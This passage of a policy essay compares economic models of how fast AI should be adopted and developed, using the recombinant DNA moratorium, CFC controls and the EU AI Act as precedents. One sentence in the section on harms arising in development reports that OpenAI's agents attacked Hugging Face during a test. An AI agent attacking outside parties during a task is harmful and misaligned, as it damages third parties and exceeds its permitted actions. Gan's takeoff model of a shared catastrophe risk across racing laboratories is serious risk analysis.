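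Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example shows both effects. They set the old technology's growth rate at 2%, the discount rate at 4%, λ at 0.05, η at 0.5 and damages between one and five times a sector's output. The two technologies start equally good. Expert surveys had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 10%, which Acemoglu and Lensman doubled to 20% to allow for lesser misuses. They report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. The shares below follow from their formula.

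| Year | Adoption if new growth is 2.6% | Adoption if new growth is 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

These dates should not be taken as forecasts. The growth figures come from a McKinsey range whose top would have put new growth at 5.6%, which the model can't use because the benefits become infinite once growth exceeds the discount rate. The example also recommends a much slower pace than that at which AI has spread. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but in the example no sector should switch for roughly the first nine years, even in the faster case.

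The result about growth depends on damage increasing with capability. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman consider the case where each sector's damage is a fixed amount. Faster growth then raises the best rate of adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. The same reversal occurs among sectors whose damage is smaller than their output. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that many feared harms from AI grow with its abilities, which is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation. It is less obvious for biased hiring software, where a better program might make fewer unfair decisions.

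This result doesn't give much support to advocates of restraint either, because the model takes the technology's rapid improvement as given and examines how a society should respond to it. Waiting loses little in the model partly because the benefits still to come are so large, and that gives little reason to want smaller benefits.

### Sector taxes, uniform taxes and temporary bans

Private firms adopt too early in this model. A firm collects all the extra output but bears only part of the damage, so it weighs its private damage, γ, while the planner would weigh the full damage, δ. In one numerical illustration, γ is the square root of δ, so a firm bears 2 when its sector does damage of 4. Firms left to themselves would then complete adoption after about 31 years in the slower case and 40 in the faster, compared with about 43 and 59 years under the planner.

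A government could correct this with a yearly tax on using the new technology, set separately for each sector:

tax = μλη × (δ − γ) × QN / (ρ − gN).

This is the expected damage that the firm would otherwise ignore. If every sector pays its own tax, firms adopt exactly when the planner would want them to. The tax rises as the technology becomes more capable and falls as fears of a disaster fade. It eventually disappears if λ is greater than gN, that is, if society learns faster than the technology improves.

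A single tax for all sectors generally cannot do the same. Suppose that in two sectors from the earlier example the firm bears private damage of 1.1, but one sector does social damage of 1.2 and the other does 3. The planner would let only the less harmful sector adopt, since only its social damage is below the threshold of 1.22. Each firm weighs a gain of 0.50 a year against an expected private loss of 0.41, so both adopt. Sector taxes would be about 0.08 for the less harmful sector, which would still adopt, and 1.43 for the other, which would wait. A uniform tax has to exceed 0.09 to stop the more harmful sector, and any tax that high also stops the less harmful one.

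A uniform tax can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, because that order depends only on the damage firms bear themselves. The tax gives the right result only if the firms that bear the most damage also cause the most. Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that this always holds, noting that AI-made disinformation could be a disaster for democracy and still make money for social media platforms. If the order is completely reversed, so that the sectors that cause the most damage bear the least, then under the best uniform tax no sector adopts the technology until a certain date, when all of them adopt it together.

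Setting an exact tax for each sector requires a lot of information, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox (regulators usually use this term for a supervised trial with a limited number of users). Sectors whose social damage is below a limit may adopt the technology freely, and the rest may not use it until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation, provided firms bear less than the full damage they cause.

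In the model, firms ignore part of the damage from adoption, so the first of the banned sectors to adopt on its own would do so too early for society. A ban that lasts slightly beyond that moment is therefore an improvement. A permanent ban would be a mistake, because every sector should eventually adopt. The best end date lies somewhere in between. Such a ban is still cruder than sector-specific taxes, and combining the ban with a uniform tax works better than using either alone.

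To impose the ban, a regulator needs only a rough ranking of sectors by potential damage. That is less than it needs to write the fairness rules described earlier, which requires knowing what would prevent a harm. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is realistic and cite the EU's proposed AI Act, which sorted systems by intended use, as an approach their results support.

This supports one part of the case for regulating uses first. If harms differ between sectors and the firms that cause them don't bear them, a government does better by holding back the dangerous uses than by slowing all uses equally. But the model compares only rules on use, including the uniform tax, and does not include a cap on training. It also doesn't support the argument against restraint on the grounds that it delays benefits, since the recommended policy keeps a useful technology out of some sectors for decades.

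### If people learn about harms only through use

In the model, a government that bans a use loses output but learns just as much about the harm. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks this assumption decides the result. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls this kind of learning "lab learning", because people discover the harm without using the technology. He contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only after they adopt the technology.

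His model has two periods, and in each the planner chooses what share of possible uses to allow. A fully adopted technology brings a benefit b per period and, if harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. Under learning by doing, the chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of uses allowed, so it rises from zero if the planner allows none to one if the planner allows all.

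Suppose b is 1, d is 3 and a benefit in the second period counts for 0.9 of one in the first. A planner who could never learn anything would adopt if the chance of harm were below one in three. Now suppose the chance is 45% and adoption can be undone. Full adoption has an expected first-period loss of 0.35. But the possibility of harm is also a reason to adopt sooner here, because the planner learns from adoption whether the technology is safe. There is a 55% chance that it is, in which case the second period brings a benefit worth 0.9. The expected value of that benefit is 0.495, which exceeds the first-period loss, so trying the technology is the better choice.

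If adoption can't be undone, the planner ends up somewhere in the middle. With a 25% chance of harm, the best choice is to allow about 78% of uses in the first period, where a planner unable to learn would allow all of them. With a 35% chance, it is to allow about 46%, where a planner unable to learn would allow none. (Two formulas in the January 2024 draft contain algebraic slips, so these figures come directly from the payoffs.)

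Gans summarises how the prospect of learning changes first-period adoption. Here, an optimist is a planner who would adopt if learning were impossible, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning by doing** | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| **Lab learning** | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

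So Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about an optimist facing an irreversible choice, but disagrees with them elsewhere. Economic Policy's web summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, goes too far in concluding that there is no reason to delay if people can learn only in the real world, because an optimist who cannot undo adoption still has a reason to wait.

The original model changes in a similar way if learning requires use. Suppose that a ban on every use left μ at 0.2 forever. In the example with an L of 1.22, the threshold would still rise as the new technology improved, but it could never pass 3. Half the sectors would never adopt the technology, however useful it became. Leaving the less harmful sectors free to adopt it would then have the second advantage of producing evidence, provided that what happens in those sectors reveals something about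 the others. Acemoglu and Lensman had already named such experimentation as a subject for later work in their working paper, and noted that early adoption might also increase the risk.

The more realistic kind of learning depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests suit products that behave much the same in use as under test, such as drugs and building materials. They are less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but have broad effects once everybody uses it. By the same reasoning, some dangerous abilities of a model, such as helping with a cyberattack, should be easier to find before release.

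Gans's practical advice is milder than "faster" suggests. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small experiments, which would reveal harms while they can still be limited, and opposes a pause in development. But neither of his models of learning covers such a pause. He describes FLI's proposal as a pause on adoption, although it applied to training.

In another model, from *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) examine how small an experiment can be. A developer can first release a system to a limited group of users. A trial with more users is more likely to reveal something, but a modest number may be enough. They recommend that the regulator either allow release at once or require a trial, after which it approves or withdraws the system. They point out that Anthropic voluntarily did something like this in April 2026, when it restricted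 the release of its model Claude Mythos. But their model has only one developer, so it can't show whether a company would run such a trial if a rival might overtake it in the meantime.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the firm and the government agree on how likely a disaster is. Guerreiro and colleagues also find that taxes generally fail to produce the best result if developers are more optimistic than the government and it can't observe their beliefs. In the earlier example, a sector with δ = 1.5 and γ = 1.1 ought to wait, and the correct tax is 0.30. A firm that shares the government's μ of 0.2 expects total costs of 0.71 against a gain of 0.50, so it waits. A firm that puts μ at 0.05 expects total costs of only 0.40, so it pays the tax and adopts. The effect of a ban or a required trial does not depend on what the firm believes.

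In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it more widely. One firm decides how far to scale it up and can't reverse what it has done. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how much harm to others the firm ignores. The regulator gets the best guaranteed outcome by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives.

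The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the firm itself with only its own information. A firm that goes up to the cap does what the regulator would have done. If a firm stays below it, it either knows of some danger or wants to keep the option of stopping, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society does at least as well in that case. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the cap later. Of the models in this group, this one comes closest to an argument for pacing, because the cap can apply to development as well as deployment. But the model has a single firm and no separate sectors, so it cannot show whether a general cap is better than rules for each use.

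### If the harm arises in development

All of Acemoglu and Lensman's policies work by changing who uses the technology. In their model, a sector that stays with the old technology does no damage. But harm can also come from building the technology, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Such harm lowers the value of adopting and not adopting by the same amount for any given sector, so it drops out of the adoption condition and L does not change. Neither the taxes nor the temporary ban would prevent it.

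A rule that kept AI out of a few large sectors for years could leave developers with less money for training, since they pay for some of their research out of sales. This indirect effect is missing from the model, where the new technology improves at the rate gN even if nobody buys it. The model therefore gives no way to estimate the shortfall, and investors who expected the ban to end might cover it.

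The firms in this model also have no rivals. They adopt too early because others bear part of the damage. The developers in the previous section's models cut safety because a rival may win, and a use tax doesn't remove that incentive unless it reduces the value of winning.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models both the rivalry between three laboratories and the harm that can occur during development. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. Each therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed, including a better chance of the commercial prize, but bears only part of the danger it adds. Safety research continues throughout, so a slower pace gives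 it more time to reduce the danger.

In the main example, three racing laboratories finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The rule that would be best for the three together lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, without limiting speed would cut the chance only to 53.6%. One laboratory slowing down alone would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would only partly match its slowdown.

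These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not measure real risks. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. His finding that competition accounts for most of the racing therefore depends partly on how he set up the example. If developers hurry for some other reason, such as a belief that their technology will save lives, the calculation counts this as competition too. Slower development is not always safer in his model, because a slow takeoff could prolong the exposure to dangerous systems if safety researchers learned nothing from the extra time.

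Even so, Gan's model includes the decision of how fast to build the technology, which Acemoglu and Lensman leave out, but it lacks most of what is in theirs. His 69-month delay does not take into account customers' benefits or the losses of people outside the laboratories. Counting the benefits would favour a shorter delay and counting the losses a longer one, and Gan does not estimate which would matter more.

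## Two earlier technologies: recombinant DNA and ozone-depleting chemicals

Two cases from the 1970s and 1980s show how each starting point worked in practice. Biologists working on recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, put off certain experiments before the technique had produced anything to sell. With chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, the US government first banned one use, and countries agreed to limit production more than nine years later.

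### A pause on two kinds of experiment

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague warned him that the result might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed that part of the work. By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to join almost any DNA, and a conference of biologists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

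In July 1974 the committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would add antibiotic resistance or toxin production to bacteria that lacked them. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, the committee asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully. It admitted that it was relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile work.

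The pause was therefore much narrower than a halt to genetic engineering. It lasted about seven months, roughly as long as the one FLI proposed for AI in 2023, but FLI's would have covered every system above a certain power, whatever its purpose. Berg's committee could list the experiments it feared because biologists had a rough idea of how each might go wrong. FLI would have struggled to write such a list because nobody could predict which abilities a training run would produce.

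### From Asilomar to graded rules

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that on the last morning they voted overwhelmingly that "the pause is over" and that work should go on with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the closing statement, including James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted research to resume without such detailed restrictions. The next day a new committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

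The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, on two scales that the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains:

- Physical containment ran from P1, which was ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out.
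- Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use a weakened strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 added feeding tests on animals to check this.

The guidelines were binding only on research that NIH funded. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress, that other federal agencies then imposed them on the researchers they funded and that most companies complied voluntarily. Congress considered bills ranging from laboratory licences to a total moratorium but passed none.

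NIH loosened the rules as evidence came in, slowly at first. It made no substantial change until December 1978, when it revised the guidelines and added a procedure for amending them. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, the revised guidelines also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should now have to justify them. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with the standard strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. In July 1981 it exempted work with that strain altogether.

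David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, had by then jointly proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties, but the NIH committee kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were free of regulation and researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

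### What the pause delayed

Scientists were already arguing about the drawbacks of caution in January 1973, at an earlier Asilomar meeting on tumour viruses. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who said that safety precautions would take money from research and lengthen the search for a way to control cancer. He thought five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives saved. Watson objected that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research.

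Human insulin, the first medicine made with recombinant DNA to reach patients, gives a way to estimate the loss. The company Genentech and its research partners made it in bacteria in 1978, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1982. Even if the 1974 pause had delayed every later step by its full length, patients would have waited about seven months longer. The true figure is probably smaller. Berg and Singer say that useful products in general took longer than scientists had predicted because manipulating genes turned out to be hard. People with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so a delay would not have left them without treatment.

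The guidelines may have delayed research more than the pause did, because they remained strict for years. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimates that Asilomar and the committee together set research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". He attributes much of the trouble to the lack of a procedure for amending the guidelines. Without one, a proposal to relax the rules could look like an attempt to break them. Walters, Berg and Singer were all judging a process they had taken part in. Watson was harsher, later calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

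Restricting experiments also made it harder to find out whether they were dangerous. Fredrickson, who directed NIH during most of the dispute, writes that the rules adopted at Asilomar "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Gans raised the same problem about technologies whose harms people discover only through use. The graded rules partly solved it by letting researchers continue under containment, and in 1977 experts concluded that the standard *E. coli* strain was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. A pause on all the experiments until someone proved them safe might have lasted much longer.

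### Why the biologists kept to it

Berg and Singer say that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, although many disliked it. Molecular biologists had little to gain from breaking it secretly, even though they competed fiercely to be first with a discovery and the models of races described earlier might therefore suggest cheating. To get credit, they had to publish, and publishing a deferred experiment would have revealed the breach to everyone in the field.

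Once the guidelines were in force, NIH could also withhold money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without permission. According to Walters, NIH's penalties affected Cline's existing grants and his chances of winning new ones for three years. In the short races modelled by Han and colleagues, punishment fails because it takes away a firm's current income but not the final prize. A biologist who broke the rules, by contrast, risked losing both the credit and the funding to continue.

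An AI company is in a different position because it can profit from a model without publishing its training methods. Commercial interest in recombinant DNA was only beginning during the pause. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Genentech was founded in 1976. The moratorium shows that a competitive profession can hold back for a few months, but it did not have to withstand pressure from companies with products and investors.

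It is also unclear what universal observance means for military research. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson was not at Asilomar. Meselson was a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat to the others. States dealt with weapons separately, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the conference. In 1982 the NIH committee decided against its own ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons because it thought the convention already covered this. But the convention had no inspection system. The Soviet Union had joined the convention and sent scientists to Asilomar, yet it ran a large secret weapons programme that included genetic engineering.

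### The ban on spray cans

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their theory that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Spray cans were the obvious use to restrict first. Bohm reports in *Controlling Refrigerant Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons* that aerosols accounted for 62% of US use of the two main CFCs in 1974 and 66% of use across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

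In March 1978 three US agencies ordered an end to "non-essential" CFC propellants, such as those in deodorants and hair sprays. The EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) lists the deadlines. Chemical companies had to stop making the gases for most aerosols in October. Manufacturers had to stop filling cans with them in December, and nobody could ship existing stock between states after April 1979. The agencies exempted some medical inhalers, contraceptive foams, aircraft maintenance products and certain other sprays.

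Consumers lost very little. Before the ban, many manufacturers had already switched to other gases or to mechanical pumps, and US emissions of fluorocarbons from aerosols had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The aerosol industry kept growing. *Aerosols, Sterilants, Miscellaneous Uses and Carbon Tetrachloride* (UN Environment Programme, 2002) reports a record of more than 10 billion aerosol products worldwide in 2001, fewer than 1% of which used CFCs.

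The ban was less effective at protecting the ozone layer. The figures below, in thousands of tonnes, come from adding up sales of the two main CFCs in the UN climate convention's (UNFCCC) *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002). Sales follow production closely, though UNFCCC doesn't list the countries covered.

| Use | 1976 | 1982 | 1987 | 1993 | 2000 |
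|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | 432 | 208 | 225 | 19 | 2 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 155 | 180 | 247 | 206 | 19 |
| Foams | 112 | 177 | 291 | 126 | 8 |
| Other | 52 | 34 | 44 | 10 | 5 |
| **Total** | **751** | **599** | **807** | **362** | **34** |

CFC sales for aerosols fell by almost half between 1976 and 1987, but sales for all other uses rose by 83%. Foam makers, who used CFCs to blow bubbles into insulation and cushions, bought 2.6 times as much as before. By 1987 total sales were higher than in 1976. Most of this growth would probably have happened without the aerosol ban, since people were buying more refrigerators, air conditioners and insulation, but the ban did nothing to stop it. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected to decide within about a year whether to control CFCs in refrigerators and other products, but its *Regulatory History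 of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) has no entry between the aerosol ban and September 1987.

The fall in aerosol use still left more time to deal with ozone depletion. If aerosol sales had stayed at their 1976 level through 1987, and other uses had grown as they did, the world would have bought about 2.1 million tonnes more of the two chemicals, nearly three years' total sales at the 1976 rate. The US ban did not cause all of the fall, because more than half the drop between 1976 and 1982 came before the end of 1978, when the ban had barely begun. Some companies were responding to worried customers, and others may have switched because they expected the ban.

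### A limit on total production

In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, promising to cut their production and imports of certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998. Later agreements required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in industrialised countries. Sales of the two main CFCs had fallen below half of their 1986 level by 1993, five years before the original deadline.

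The Montreal Protocol limited the total supply of CFCs and let each country decide who would get what remained. Users who could switch easily did so first. Between 1987 and 1993, CFC sales fell by 92% for aerosols and 57% for foam, but by only 17% for refrigeration, where replacing CFCs often meant changing the equipment. A regulator restricting individual uses would have had to find out which industries could switch and write a rule for each.

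Acemoglu and Lensman found that separate taxes for each sector work better than a uniform one, but in their model sectors differ in how much damage they do. A kilogram of CFC-12 damages the ozone layer in much the same way whether it escapes from a spray can or a refrigerator, so a single limit suited the problem. AI partly resembles each case. A limit on the total amount of AI would be a poor way to prevent biased hiring. But rules for hiring, lending and medicine could all succeed without reducing the dangers that arise during development, much as the aerosol ban succeeded while total CFC sales grew.

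### Exemptions for essential uses

A complete phase-out would have taken CFCs away from people who still needed them. In 1992 the countries in the protocol agreed on a test for exempting essential uses. A use counts as essential if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for society to function, and if no acceptable substitute is technically and economically feasible. Governments applied for a specific quantity, and companies could make new CFCs for that use only if existing or recycled stocks could not meet the need.

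Inhalers for asthma and other lung diseases became the main exempt use of CFCs. The exemptions let patients keep their medicine while manufacturers developed and tested inhalers with different propellants, and governments ended them as replacements became available. In the United States, CFC inhalers containing albuterol, a common asthma drug, went off the market at the end of 2008. Cheap generic inhalers disappeared with them, and many Americans had to pay more for patented replacements.

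The exemptions answer much of the objection about delayed benefits, at least for known benefits. Similar exemptions would be harder to write into a limit on training AI. The CFC in an inhaler cannot also be used in hairspray, so an exemption for medicine covers only medicine. But a frontier model trained under an exemption for medical research could also write software or help with a cyberattack. The government would then need rules on access and use to keep the exemption from undermining the limit. Narrow scientific models, such as those that only predict protein shapes, would be easier to exempt.

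Exemptions also can't protect benefits that nobody has thought of yet. This mattered little for CFCs, because companies had sold them for decades and their uses were familiar. But many of the benefits people expect from more capable AI are discoveries that no one can name in an application for an exemption.

### How far the comparisons reach

Writers on AI have used both cases as precedents. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes the Asilomar measures as effective and cites a 2015 study by Grace, who found parallels with AI in the newness of the risks and in how hard it was to reason about them. These parallels concern what people knew. The incentives and the practical conditions for enforcement were less alike:

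| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | CFCs in 1987 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actors** | A small field whose leaders knew one another | Few producers, many users | Few leading developers, many followers and users |
| **Verification** | Open publication, but no check on secret work | Production and trade records, and measurements of the air | Chips and electricity are countable, but software progress is hard to see |
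| **Substitutes** | Weakened bacteria for the same experiments | Ready for aerosols, later for refrigeration | Smaller models for some tasks, none for the highest capability |
| **Military value** | Possible weapons, under a separate treaty | Small | High |
| **Commercial value** | Mostly in the future | Moderate, and producers could sell the replacements | Very high already |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol to scientific agreement about the danger, identifiable alternatives to the chemicals, and financial and technical help that made joining attractive to developing countries. It argues that AI governance could take similar steps, such as sharing safety research and compensating those who lose from safety measures. But it considers AI harder to govern, because development moves faster, involves more varied actors and affects competition more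 immediately.

The number of actors a government must regulate depends on what it wants to limit. In 1978, the United States had only five producers of bulk fluorocarbons but far more businesses that used them. Similarly, only a few frontier AI developers can afford the largest training runs, but they have a vast number of customers. A limit on the largest runs would need to cover few companies, at least until others could reach the same capability more cheaply.

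A more serious difference is that limits on AI would be harder to verify. Atmospheric scientists can detect CFCs in the air, and in 2018 they found evidence that somebody was making CFC-11 in secret. No similar measurement would reveal a forbidden training run. Inspectors could count chips in a data centre, but better algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same chips, so a limit on computing power would have to fall over time to hold capability steady. Limits on CFC-11 don't have this problem, because a tonne of it does no more damage today than it did in 1987.

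*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes further in using CFCs as a precedent. It proposes a single international body to do the most advanced AI research, with a global moratorium on unauthorised models, and cites the move from CFCs to safer hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). The comparison is weak on substitutes, because chemical companies could replace CFCs with a product that did the same job. Under the proposal, AI companies would still have something to sell, since most current development could continue, but they would lose the frontier models they are competing to build. HFCs also spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the countries in the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut them too.

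## The EU AI Act: rules on uses, then on models

The European Union's AI Act, like US controls on CFCs, started as a law about particular uses. Legislators later added rules on the underlying technology, but they never set a limit comparable to the Montreal Protocol's cap on total production. By December 2026 the Act's duties on the most capable models applied, but most of its duties on risky uses did not, even though legislators had written the rules on uses first.

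### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), the draft concentrated on how people would use AI systems and on the risks of each use. The Commission sorted systems into four groups:

- Prohibited uses included social scoring by public authorities and systems that manipulate people into harming themselves.
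- High-risk uses included recruitment, credit scoring and the marking of exams. Companies could sell systems for these purposes only if they met requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The same applied to AI that served as a safety component in products the EU already regulated, such as medical devices and lifts.
- Some uses carried only a duty of transparency. A chatbot's provider, for instance, had to make sure that people knew they were talking to a machine.
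- All other uses carried no new duties.

A system's group depended mainly on its intended purpose. Sorting by purpose worked well for a program that ranks job applicants, because its maker knows what the program is for and roughly whom it could harm.

### Models with no single purpose

Regulating AI by its intended use worked badly for large language models. The same model can draft emails, mark essays and rank applicants, so its developer could sell it without naming any high-risk purpose. A small company that built a hiring product on it would then have had to meet all the high-risk requirements, including those on training data it had never seen. Treating every such model as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring would have forced developers to prepare for an enormous number of uses that might never happen.

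The Council, which represents the member states' governments, was already working on this problem when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A week later it adopted a position that would have extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. ChatGPT then made the problem hard to ignore. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act's separate section on models and its "somewhat artificial distinction" between a model and a system that uses it originated in the months after the release.

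In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of foundation models, the term then used for models that companies could adapt to many tasks. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then began negotiating a common text. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reports that they had agreed on a tiered approach, with stricter controls for the most powerful models, before those three governments objected.

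### The three governments' objection

On 18 November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" and that the risks lay in applications. They opposed the tiers and what they called "un-tested norms" for foundation models.

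They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities, limits and test results. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct this, the EU could introduce penalties after studying what had gone wrong.

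This is the uses-first position with a light duty on models. The three governments also had commercial reasons for it, since they wanted European companies to succeed in what they called "the global race of AI". Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters, as quoted by DailyAI, that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to play in the top league. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were both developing foundation models.

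One idea in the negotiations was to bind only the largest providers, most of them American. The governments opposed this, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, even though it would have exempted smaller European providers. They feared that customers would trust those smaller providers less if they had no rules to follow.

Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, accused France, Germany and Italy of giving in to industry claims that the Act would curb innovation, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). She called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one.

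The three governments lost on the main point, because the deal reached in December 2023 put binding duties on models, with two tiers and fines. Taylor Wessing does say that the compromise text behind the final talks weakened the rules overall. But in this episode competition worked against the rules on models. The governments that feared falling behind were content to keep the rules on uses, which is some evidence against the claim that competition will erode use rules in particular.

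### The two layers as enacted

The Act became law in 2024 with two sets of rules. One still covers systems according to their use, and the other covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies can build into many products.

Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers who release their models openly are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, test the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

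The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are calculations such as additions or multiplications. Ten thousand chips each doing 400 trillion of these a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

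Suppose a software company builds a tool for screening job applications on a model above the threshold. Three parties then have duties:

| | Duty under the Act | Applies from | Main regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer of the model** | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, inform the software company | August 2025 | The Commission's AI Office |
| **Software company** | Manage the risks of the hiring tool, check its data, document it, make human oversight possible | December 2027 | National authority |
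| **Employer** | Follow the instructions, assign someone to oversee the tool, tell applicants about it | December 2027 | National authority |

If the model's developer also made the hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise both. Until December 2027, an applicant whom the tool rejects unfairly must rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

The duties on models do not limit the pace of development. A developer whose model crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it does not need permission to train or release the model, and it may immediately use the model to build a more capable one. Models above the threshold must also be tested, which may slow all developers that sell them in the EU a little, but each developer still gains by finishing the tests quickly.

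In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described global competition as tough and saw a clear danger that companies would release insufficiently tested products. Her remedy was to enforce the Act, and she did not propose a slowdown.

### The timetable

Legislators staggered the Act's start dates, then changed some of them in July 2026 with an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties on listed high-risk uses would have begun.

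| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; machine-readable marks on the output of older generative systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on developers of models already on the market before August 2025 |
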